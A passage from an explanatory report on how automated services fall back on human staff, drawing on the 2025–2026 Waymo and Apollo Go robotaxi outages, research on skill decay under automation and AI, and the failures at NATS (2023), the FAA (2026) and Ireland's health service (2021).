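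Firefighters and police officers moved some of the worst-placed cars. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency department, said at a hearing in March 2026 that they were becoming "default roadside assistance" (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Waymo's representatives acknowledged at the hearing that the company relied on them too much. A company that uses emergency crews as its manual fallback will need them most when they are busiest.

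According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo apologised at the hearing and said it had given its hotline staff more training and introduced a way to prioritise urgent problems. It had also told its regulator that a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals now triggers an internal alert, and that it can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. It would not tell the city supervisors how many remote staff it has per car in service, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

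### Baidu in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. The cars apparently lost contact with their remote team altogether, whereas the cars in San Francisco could reach theirs but the team was too busy. Police received the first reports at 8.57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). At least 100 cars stopped, according to a traffic officer cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

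The Chinese news site Ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the failure to a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform. This triggered each car's "minimal risk" response, which was to stop where it was. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, had also thought a communication failure more likely than a fault in the driving software. Baidu had not published the cause or its remedies by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026).

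Stopping on an elevated ring road at night left passengers in live traffic lanes, and some drivers ran into the back of the stopped cars. Police reported no injuries. The doors opened, but many passengers thought it safer to stay inside than to walk among fast traffic. The cars' designers had treated stopping as a safe state, which is reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but these passengers had good reason to disagree.

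Help was slow and uneven. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* describes a passenger whose 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. Customer service didn't answer him, and after about half an hour a recorded voice blamed a "network issue". His car left the main carriageway only once its emergency system responded. Another passenger told reporters that the emergency button kept cutting off and that it took more than 20 phone calls to reach anyone, according to Ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A third got through in seconds and climbed out. Traffic police eventually freed some of the stranded passengers.

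Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day. It resumed about four months later, in early August, but only in outlying districts with simpler roads. Meanwhile, the chief scientist of Baidu's self-driving division left, and a new manager took over the taxi product. Ifeng reports that the division's main goal shifted from test mileage and permits towards profit. None of these changes shows whether a car in Wuhan would now behave differently if it lost its connection.

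The national government reacted more broadly. In April it stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars, so companies could not enlarge their fleets, begin new tests or enter more cities, as Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) and Gioino reported. The suspension did not take existing fleets elsewhere off the road. It lasted about three months, and San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reported in July that China was authorising robotaxis again.

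### Why the queue grows so fast

A remote team that copes easily on most days can lose control within minutes. In an invented example, a fleet has 1,000 cars and 20 remote staff. Each request takes one person one minute, so the staff can clear 20 requests a minute.

On a normal day, each car drives for 100 minutes between requests. The fleet then sends about 10 requests a minute, and the staff are busy half the time. During a blackout, each car meets so many dark traffic signals that it drives for only 10 minutes between requests. If every car got an answer at once, its cycle would last 11 minutes and the fleet would send 1,000 ÷ 11 = 91 requests a minute, but the staff can still clear only 20 a minute.

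Staff answer 20 cars a minute, so it takes them 50 minutes to answer all 1,000 cars once. In those 50 minutes, each car drives for 10 minutes, waits in the queue for 39 and spends one with a member of staff. At any moment about 800 cars are standing still, although none of them is broken. The table gives the results for other request rates, assuming that requests arrive evenly.

| Driving time between requests | Staff needed to avoid a queue | Standing time per request | Cars standing at once |
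|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 10 | 1 minute | 10 |
| 49 minutes | 20 | 1 minute | 20 |
| 30 minutes | 33 | 20 minutes | 400 |
| 10 minutes | 91 | 40 minutes | 800 |

The fleet has almost no queue while driving time stays above 49 minutes, and managers have no sign of how close they are to trouble. Once driving time falls below that threshold, each further minute lost adds a minute of standing.

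The change is also quick. At the start of the blackout, 1,000 moving cars send about 100 requests a minute and the staff clear 20, so the number of stopped cars grows by about 80 a minute. The growth slows later because waiting cars send no new requests. About 500 cars are stopped after 10 minutes and about 690 after 20. Even if the company could call in more staff within half an hour, most of the fleet would already have stopped.

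Average demand is a poor guide to staffing because cars do not always get into difficulty independently. One car may be stopped by a delivery van and another by a fallen branch, and across a large fleet such unrelated problems roughly even out. With an average of 10 independent requests a minute, more than 20 would arrive in only about one minute in 600. A blackout, however, causes the same problem for all the cars at once, and this shared demand can disable a fallback just as a shared power supply can. Yet six hours of blackout a year would raise the annual average only from about 10 requests a minute to 10.06, so a manager who set staffing by that average would see no reason to change it.

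Real queues can be worse than this one. Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, points out in his commentary *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Stopped cars also block other driverless cars, which then need help themselves. Answering requests strictly in order would be a mistake in such a jam, because one answer to the car at the front may free the ten behind it.

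Nobody outside Waymo can say how closely the invented fleet matches December's events. The company has not published how many people were on duty that evening or how many requests they received from its cars, and many cars crossed dark traffic signals without sending one.

A benefits office can have the same problem. Suppose its AI normally passes 50 difficult claims a day to the twelve staff, who can decide 60 a day. One morning the tax authority changes the format of its income data, and the AI becomes unsure about 300 claims a day. The backlog then grows by 240 a day. It keeps growing because new claimants keep applying, whereas the queue of cars levels off because a stopped car sends no more requests. But the office has a better chance of noticing in time, since its queue takes days to reach a size that the cars' queue reaches in minutes.

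### Letting the cars decide more alone

Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively" and request help less often. If the cars in the invented fleet needed help only a fifth as often, each would drive for 50 minutes between requests, just above the threshold, and the long queue would disappear. Achieving the same result through staffing would require at least 91 people on duty instead of 20, and most would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

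The drawback is that nobody checks the decisions the cars now make alone. In a six-hour blackout, the fleet would face well over 30,000 questions if it kept moving, and four in five would no longer reach a person. If one unchecked answer in 10,000 were dangerous, the cars would make two or three dangerous crossings. Stopping is also dangerous, as the delayed ambulance and the collisions in Wuhan show. The choice between moving and stopping therefore depends on how often staff used to catch a real error, which Waymo has not published. If they almost always confirmed the car's plan, the company lost little by dropping the check.

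The evidence since then is mixed. Waymo cars contributed to gridlock again on the Fourth of July 2026, and the mayor asked for state rules on driverless cars in emergencies and at major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). The signals had not failed this time, so a remedy for blackouts may not have applied. In November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to Kelety's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). It did so because cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones and ignored police, according to Focal News' *California DMV Bars Waymo Robotaxis From All Freeways, Citing Safety Hazards* (2026). No published source connects the ban with the changes after the blackout. But the incidents behind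 it show that a car can act decisively and still be wrong, and that consulting a person less often is safe only in situations the software handles well.

The Wuhan case is the strongest argument for making cars more independent. A car that has lost its connection can't reach remote staff, however many there are. Ifeng reports that the final draft of a Chinese safety standard, completed in June, requires a car to handle on its own a lost connection or a failure of remote help. China published the standard in August, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

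If a car asked for help and got no answer within a minute, it could still act independently by pulling over at the next safe place rather than driving on. It would lose time, but an ambulance could get past. Zhu similarly thought the cars in Wuhan should ideally have been able to reach the roadside. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition of a "minimal risk condition" needs a minimum standard. In his view, a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably shouldn't count as one that can manage without a driver. A car at the kerb can also wait much longer before serious harm results, so remote staff could clear the junctions first.

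A company can also reduce demand on its remote team by pausing service before trouble starts. After Waymo cars held up traffic in floods in mid-November 2026, the company agreed to pause its San Francisco service from 23 November, ahead of another storm (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). The pause began at 4 a.m. and had no fixed end (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Because the cars were already off the street, the remote team faced no surge. This only works for events that can be forecast, which excludes most substation fires. It also leaves passengers to find other transport. San Francisco still has buses and human taxi drivers, but a city whose only taxis were driverless would have none during such a pause.

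## How fast does manual skill fade, and what if staff never learned it?

Waymo's remote staff answered questions from cars every day, so they were still in practice when the blackout came, though short of time. A benefits office that falls back on manual work may have to rely on people who last decided an ordinary claim years ago, or who have never decided one. The first group may have lost the skill through lack of use (deskilling), while the second may never have acquired it, having worked with AI since the start of their careers (never-skilling). Psychologists have studied how skills fade for more than a century. There is much less direct evidence on never-skilling, although it is the main risk where no manual service ever existed.

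### How quickly unused skills fade

The best-known figures come from a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, who collected 189 results from 53 articles. Each result compared how well people did a task just after training and after a period without practice. Tatel (2023) reproduces these figures in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*. He also repeated the analysis on studies from the same era, but only for skills that involve movement, such as typing or surgery.

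The table gives the average loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. An average performer who loses one standard deviation falls to a level that about five in six people exceeded at the end of training. The number of results is in brackets.

| Time without use | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel, accuracy of movement skills |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 1.01 (89) | 0.13 (91) |
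| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 (13) | 0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 (19) | 0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 (7) | 0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
| More than a year | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

Arthur and colleagues had three further results for gaps of less than a day, in which people lost almost no skill. They generally found larger losses after longer gaps, but the figures in their column don't rise steadily. About half of their results came from gaps of a week or less and only three from gaps of more than a year, so there is least evidence for the long gaps that matter most to a fallback.

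The large early losses in the 1998 figures probably come partly from mental tasks, such as memorising nonsense syllables, which Tatel left out. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.15 for mental tasks and 0.75 for physical ones. Accuracy also declined more than speed, with losses of 1.02 and 0.33.

The evidence is less clear for tasks with a fixed sequence of steps. Earlier reviewers had concluded that people forget these faster than continuous tasks, such as keeping a sight on a moving target. Arthur and colleagues found the opposite, but most of their continuous tasks were also mental ones. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis limited to training for work, found more forgetting in tasks with fixed steps, as the earlier reviewers had, and also in tasks that demand more thought.

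These studies didn't test people deciding benefits claims, but a caseworker's skill at deciding ordinary claims might fade fairly quickly, because the work is mostly mental, follows fixed steps and has to be accurate. However, the same meta-analysis found only modest forgetting for complex tasks, and a claim from someone with three part-time jobs is complex.

A larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), found that people lose an average of about 0.08 standard deviations of accuracy in movement skills per month. After about six and a half months they have lost half of the accuracy they gained in training, and after about 13 months half of the speed. The journal article draws on nearly the same data as Tatel's thesis.

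An authority couldn't use these rates to decide when its own staff need retraining. In Tatel's analysis, the length of the gap explained only about 14% of the variation between accuracy results, so the job, the people and the original training matter a great deal. Some skills fade much faster than average. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in it.

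### Airline pilots who still fly, but rarely by hand

Most of these experiments involved a complete break from the task. Staff who work alongside automation, such as airline pilots, stay in the job and may practise parts of it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator. In some phases the pilots flew without either the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Only two ever practised this way in their normal work.

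The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. On the way to the airport, pilots without either aid left the assigned course once in 48 attempts. They strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed seven times, compared with four times on autopilot. They had more trouble in the hectic minutes after an abandoned landing, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the hand-flown conditions.

The pilots did worse at the mental side of flying. The researchers took away the computer that tracks the route, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, which none of them still practised. They remembered how to work the equipment but lost track of where they were and what came next. All but one could tune in a beacon, but seven misplaced the point where they should have abandoned the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and only one completed the exercise without an error.

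Casner and colleagues also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, then blocked the airspeed sensors, much as ice probably did on Air France 447. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but 15 let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

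During the session, an experimenter regularly asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow what the automation is doing keep their mental skills sharper. But some pilots may be less attentive both in the simulator and on real flights, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

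It also can't show how much each pilot had lost, because the pilots hadn't taken the same test before they began to rely on automation. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer tested pilots after training and again after four months without flying. The pilots could still control the aircraft largely as well as before, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had declined significantly.

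Hand-flying skill can fade too. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites tests of 126 randomly selected airline pilots. Recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a precision approach by hand than total flying experience. Similarly, a caseworker with twenty years of service could be a poor choice for the fallback if they spent the last ten supervising an AI.

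### Doctors who worked with AI

The most direct evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera passes them. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced this software in late 2021 and then used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date.

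*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a summary by a Stanford gastroenterologist, gives the main results of a study of 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

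Because the study was observational, something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Zhou points out that the two groups of patients differed, and that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could greatly affect what they found. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the season or a general trend might explain the result. Its search found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling in clinicians.

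The share of women among the patients fell from 62% to 55%. The doctors were more likely to find adenomas in men, so this change alone should have raised the detection rate, which strengthens the finding that it fell. Budzyń and Romańczyk, who led the study, told GI & Hepatology News that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors. But Zhou cautions that there were too few examinations to analyse each doctor separately.

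Three months also seems a very short time for such experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma, especially as they were still doing some examinations without AI. A change of habit is more plausible. Zhou describes an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking growths. A doctor who kept that habit in an unaided examination would miss more growths, even if they still knew how to recognise them.

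A Norwegian trial found no such fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

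| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that range, but its own interval, 0.53 to 0.89, overlaps with it. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline. Both studies could miss a loss of skill because doctors may also improve with time.

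The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors still used AI on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it completely. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians had also not measurably improved with the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. Many of the doctors did a hundred or more examinations in the final phase, so its average could hide a dip in the first few. That dip would matter in a manual fallback, because staff have to perform on the first day.

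### When nobody learned the work by hand

All of these pilots and doctors had learned to work by hand before automation took over part of the job. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if future pilots receive less manual training at the start. In an AI-first service, less initial manual training is the norm. New recruits to the UAE's federal government, for example, will be trained first in AI agents.

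Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who use AI agents may never develop the basic skills needed to become experts, and so may be unable to take over when the agents fail. Direct tests are rare. Gan and Gan cite a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin on people learning a programming library, a set of ready-made functions. AI assistance could affect what people learned, depending on how they used it. The experiment covered learning one tool, so it can't show what happens over a career.

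The best evidence against never-skilling comes from Kraków. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. All six completed at least 500 supervised examinations. The researchers then looked at each doctor's first 1,000 examinations done alone and without AI. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found flat growths, which are easy to overlook, in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1%.

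With 6,000 patients, chance variation between patients is unlikely to explain the difference, but differences between the doctors easily could, since each group had only three. The training also differed from work in an AI-first service. The trainees handled the camera, inspected the bowel themselves and had a supervisor, while the AI flagged what they might have missed. Orzeszko and colleagues think the trainees learned to look more carefully because of the frequent alerts. In the benefits office, the AI decides ordinary claims before any person sees them, so staff get no such practice or correction.

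How a service divides work between recruits and the AI may therefore affect their learning more than whether it uses AI at all. Recruits who decide a claim before seeing the AI's answer could learn faster than those who work without AI, but recruits who only handle appeals might not learn to decide an ordinary claim at normal speed even after ten years.

A rusty expert also has an advantage over someone who never learned the skill. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that people relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it, although an emergency may not leave time even for relearning. In an early experiment that Tatel describes, a researcher named Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for more than two years, then retrained over 11 days.

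One typist is weak evidence, but his figures give an idea of what the difference could mean for the benefits office. Suppose its twelve staff work at half speed while they learn, deciding 60 of the 100 urgent claims that arrive each day. The queue then grows by 40 claims a day, reaching 440 if they need 11 days to recover an old skill, or 2,000 if they need 50 days to learn the work for the first time. At full speed they decide 120 urgent claims a day, which shortens the queue by only 20 a day. Clearing it would take 22 working days for staff who had done the work before and 100 for beginners.

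### Why a better AI can leave a weaker fallback

An authority might know all this and still let its staff's skills decline, because maintaining those skills costs money and the AI rarely fails. Gan and Gan modelled this choice mathematically for an organisation that uses both people and an automated checker to find errors in its work. The organisation decides how much practice and training to pay for by weighing the cost against the harm from missed errors.

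The model adds up three sources of evidence about each piece of work:

E = basic evidence + human skill + checker

The share of errors that the organisation catches is then

share caught = Φ(√E − 1.645)

Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. The number 1.645 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, so reviewers can't catch every error by rejecting everything. When the checker fails, its term drops to zero.

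For example, suppose basic evidence is worth 0.25, human skill 2.46 and the checker 6.25. Their sum, E, is 8.96, its square root is 2.99, and the organisation catches about 91% of errors, which is Φ(1.35). Without the checker, E is 2.71, its square root is about 1.65, and the organisation catches only half of the errors.

The important step is what the organisation does when it buys a better checker. Each extra unit of human skill now prevents fewer errors on a normal day, so the organisation pays for less of it. The simulated results, after a long spell in which the checker has worked, are as follows:

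| Checker | Its evidence | Human skill kept | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 16.00 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the strong checker, the organisation stops routine practice, even though nobody in the model is careless and the organisation bears the full consequences of its errors. Over a long period that includes failures, it misses 8.8% of errors with the strong checker and 15.0% with the weak one. During the failures themselves, however, it misses 41.3% with the strong checker and 23.0% with the weak one. An authority that judged its AI by average results would therefore prefer the strong checker, despite its weaker fallback.

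Gan and Gan conclude that an authority should set a minimum for what people can do without the AI, separately from its targets for normal days. In their example, requiring staff to always be able to catch half of the errors adds nothing to the organisation's costs with the weak and medium checkers, but adds about 15% with the strong one.

They also calculate how much skill an organisation must hold in reserve if it plans to retrain staff after a failure. If it needs skill K, keeps a share q of its skill each period, and must wait L periods for new training to have any effect, it must start with at least K ÷ q^(L−1). If staff lose 10% of their skill per period and training takes four periods to have any effect, the organisation must start with at least K ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37 times the skill it needs. The margin can be smaller if the emergency work keeps staff in practice, as it probably would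 in a benefits office.

Another way to cope is to tolerate more false alarms. If the organisation with the strong checker allows false alarms on 20% of correct work instead of 5%, it catches 50.6% of errors at the start of a failure, up from 21.5%. The benefits office would then have to hold back one correct claim in five for a second look, which twelve people could hardly manage.

All these results come from simulations, and a "period" does not correspond to any particular number of weeks. The central result also holds only if human skill and the checker can replace each other. If the checker's output needs an expert to interpret it, a better checker could make skill more valuable. The model also covers only finding errors, whereas the staff of a benefits office would have to make the decisions themselves. It is most useful for explaining why a sensible manager might let a fallback shrink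 as the AI improves.

### Keeping the skill in use

Simulators let people practise rare failures safely. Gan and Gan cite a review in which medical training with simulators and deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. Casner and colleagues think that ordinary computer-based simulators might maintain pilots' navigation and diagnosis skills, since practising these doesn't require a realistic cockpit. By the same reasoning, a casework simulator could be very cheap. A benefits office could use old claims with the names removed, provided somebody had checked the right answers.

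The practice cases need to vary, because an office that rehearses the same twenty claims every year would mostly teach its staff to handle those twenty. Casner's pilots gained little from whatever earlier practice they had with faulty instruments.

Returning real work to people for part of their time, as Bainbridge suggested, avoids this problem because they handle whatever cases come in that day. In the benefits office, each of the twelve staff could spend one day in every ten deciding ordinary claims without AI. At ten claims a day, they would decide an average of 12 of the 1,000 daily claims, which would take the equivalent of 1.2 full-time posts. They should decide each claim before they see the AI's answer because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, people tend to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Comparing the two answers afterwards would give staff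 feedback and might also reveal errors by the AI.

No study shows whether one day in ten is enough for casework. For comparison, American nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter to keep an active licence, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. The benefits office could likewise require a caseworker who had missed several practice days to work with a colleague for a week before joining the emergency rota.

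Encouragement alone is weaker. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, according to Gan and Gan, government auditors found that the regulator was not well placed to determine how often pilots did so. Managers of an AI-first service would also be tempted to skip practice on busy days, so they need at least to record how much practice each staff member does.

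Rotation spreads the practice across more people. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it mainly to protect the attention of people who supervise AI agents, and they recommend separate measures to preserve those people's knowledge of the work. In the benefits office, staff could move between appeals, supervision and ordinary claims, so that the fallback would not depend on two or three specialists. The most extensive example is London's Docklands trains, each of which carries someone who can drive it. Rotation cannot maintain a skill that no one on the staff has, however, so a new service needs to train its recruits properly first. If each recruit had to decide 500 claims under supervision, matching the number of examinations the Kraków doctors completed, this would take 50 working days at ten claims a day.

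Casner and colleagues also consider asking pilots to monitor the automation more actively, which would cost almost nothing. They doubt that this can work, because people find it hard to keep paying attention to a system that rarely fails.

### Who could teach the work?

Training requires experienced staff to teach it, and an older service may lose them without noticing. Suppose the benefits office has two experienced caseworkers left, and each can supervise two trainees at a time for 50 days. Training twelve people would take three rounds, or 150 working days, which is about seven months. If both caseworkers retire in six months, they will leave before the third round is finished, even if training starts today.

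It could ask them to come back, but their skills would be fading and the rules may have changed. It could also have them write everything down before they leave, as consultants advised SkyTrain to do with its maintenance staff. This should work better for casework than for a physical skill. The law on housing support and the record of past decisions would survive even if every caseworker left, so a newcomer with legal training could work out how to decide a claim. They would still need practice to work quickly and to sense which claims look wrong.

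An AI-first service has this problem from its opening day, because it has no former caseworkers to ask. Its first instructors would have to come from an authority that still decides claims by hand. After that, each group of staff could teach the next, as long as the practice days continued. If the practice days lapsed for a few years, the instructors would be people who had only read about the work.

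While it is running, the AI could do some of the teaching by supplying practice claims, explaining the rules and pointing out what a trainee had missed, as the software in Kraków did. But somebody has to know whether its answers are right. Gan and Gan recommend testing staff on cases that independent experts have judged. An office without such experts would have to mark its trainees against the AI's own decisions, so they would learn its mistakes too. Appeal tribunal rulings would be a more reliable answer key, but they mostly cover disputed claims and include few of the ordinary ones that staff would face in an outage.

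## How much of a service can people run by hand, and for how long?

Even well-trained staff who practise regularly can decide only a limited number of claims a day. If an AI normally decides thousands, most of those claims have to wait while it is down, so an authority needs to decide in advance how long or how large a disruption it can accept. Planners call this limit the impact tolerance, a term from resilience rules for financial firms that any service can use.

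A benefits authority might decide that nobody in urgent need should wait more than two working days for a decision, and nobody else more than ten. It could then work out how many staff it needs to meet those limits. A target for repairing the computer is not enough, because delays can continue long after the repair, as they did for air passengers after failures in Britain in 2023 and the United States in 2026. Those failures and a 2021 attack on Ireland's health service all involved ordinary software and equipment, so any lesson for AI-first services is an inference.

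### Britain's flight-planning system, 2023

NATS, the company that runs most British air traffic control, uses software to turn airlines' flight plans into a form controllers can use. According to NATS, people did most of this work by hand until 2004, so the system is a retrofit.

At 8.32 a.m. on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the software received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan contained the code DVL, which stands for both Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The software confused the two, calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it, and shut down to avoid sending controllers bad data. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and shut down too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

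Staff then had to enter plans by hand. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), they could enter about 60 an hour, whereas the software typically processes 700 to 800 an hour at busy times. The main control centre, in Swanwick, had seven terminals, which staff normally used to correct the few plans that the software rejected. Each plan took about seven minutes to enter, so reaching 60 an hour required all seven terminals. A second centre, in Prestwick, also had terminals, but nobody there had been trained to enter a full plan.

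Flights did not stop at once, because the controllers' system stores data for the next four hours. But stored data goes out of date when aircraft change speed, height or route, so staff had to update flights already in the air before they could enter new ones. NATS and Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, therefore limited the number of flights:

| Time | Limit on flights in UK airspace |
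|---|---|
| 11.00 a.m. | 360 an hour |
| 12.20 p.m. | 60 an hour |
| 1.00 p.m. | 30 an hour |
| 3.24 p.m. | NATS begins to ease the limit |
| 6.03 p.m. | No limit |

The manual service got worse as the failure went on. Stored data hid the problem for the first two hours, and the limit was lowest four and a half hours after the software stopped. Airlines also change their plans to avoid disruption, which can create extra work.

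The fallback was safe, and the reviewers found no safety incidents resulting directly from the failure. NATS reports that about 75% of planned flights operated, but the failure still affected more than 700,000 passengers and others. According to interim findings reported by Aviation News, about 300,000 people had their flights cancelled, 95,000 had delays of over three hours and 300,000 had shorter delays. Airlines cancelled 1,600 flights that day and another 400 over the next couple of days because aircraft and pilots were in the wrong places, according to The Independent. The software was working again after six hours, but the backlog of passengers lasted for the rest of the week.

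The review panel asked NATS whether it could have kept more people ready. NATS estimated that it would need about 200 extra staff, working round the clock for the busiest seven months of the year, to replace 80% of the software's capacity. These staff would cost £10.75 million a year. NATS also argued that so much typing would introduce more errors and create an unacceptable safety risk. The panel agreed that a fallback on this scale was not justified on either safety or cost grounds.

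The cost argument is weaker than it looks. The panel thought the failure probably cost airlines, passengers and others £75 million to £100 million in total, so the extra staff would pay for themselves if they prevented the whole loss from one such failure every seven to nine years. But they would prevent only part of it, and one failure in five years of operation is too little evidence to show how often to expect another. The safety argument is stronger, because a typing error could give a controller false information.

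NATS could also have shortened the failure for almost no money by calling the software's manufacturer sooner. Its engineers made contact more than four hours after the shutdown, and the manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within half an hour. The manufacturer might have needed longer if called immediately, because the engineers had ruled out several causes before they made contact. But every hour saved would have reduced the number of flights that staff had to handle by hand.

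The Civil Aviation Authority's reviewers also found that when the regulator chose which new air traffic systems to audit, it considered whether the fallback would be safe, but usually not how many flights the fallback could support. An impact tolerance would have required somebody to set that number.

### The US ground stop, 2026

From about 3.30 p.m. to 8.15 p.m. on 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped nearly all departures in the United States instead of running a reduced timetable. According to Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), a flood of data on the agency's telecommunications network had disrupted radar and radio at 17 of the 22 regional centres that guide aircraft between airports.

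L3Harris, the contractor that operates the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, but the company that sold one of the devices said the device had worked as configured. The FAA ruled out its new AI system, SMART, as a cause (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*).

About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began. Controllers still had some radio frequencies and radar feeds, and every aircraft landed safely. The controllers also used their limited capacity to keep a small urgent service of medical, police and military flights running, while everyone else waited.

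A benefits office could use the same order of priority, protecting existing payments first, then deciding urgent new claims and leaving the rest. But it could not leave the rest for long, because households would run out of money.

The US ground stop lasted less than five hours, but the disruption lasted three days and affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026). It was the second nationwide stop in under four years. The previous one, in January 2023, was the first since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026).

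### Ireland's health service, 2021

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) had to work without most of its computers for far longer. At 1 a.m. on 14 May 2021, criminals activated ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. The attack affected more than 80% of the HSE's computer systems, and the HSE switched off the rest. Doctors and nurses lost access to patient information, and laboratory staff had to write test results by hand, according to the BBC's *Irish health cyber-attack could have been even worse, report says*. Email and networked telephones failed too, so staff used mobile phones and fax machines and met in person. Parts of the service worked on paper for weeks.

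PwC reviewed the attack for the HSE, which published a redacted report that December. The HSE had more than 130,000 staff, and they still knew how to treat patients. Yet 31 of its 54 acute hospitals cancelled services, including surgery and radiotherapy, according to The Stack. Extra staff could have copied out more laboratory results, but they could not have delivered radiotherapy by hand, however many there were.

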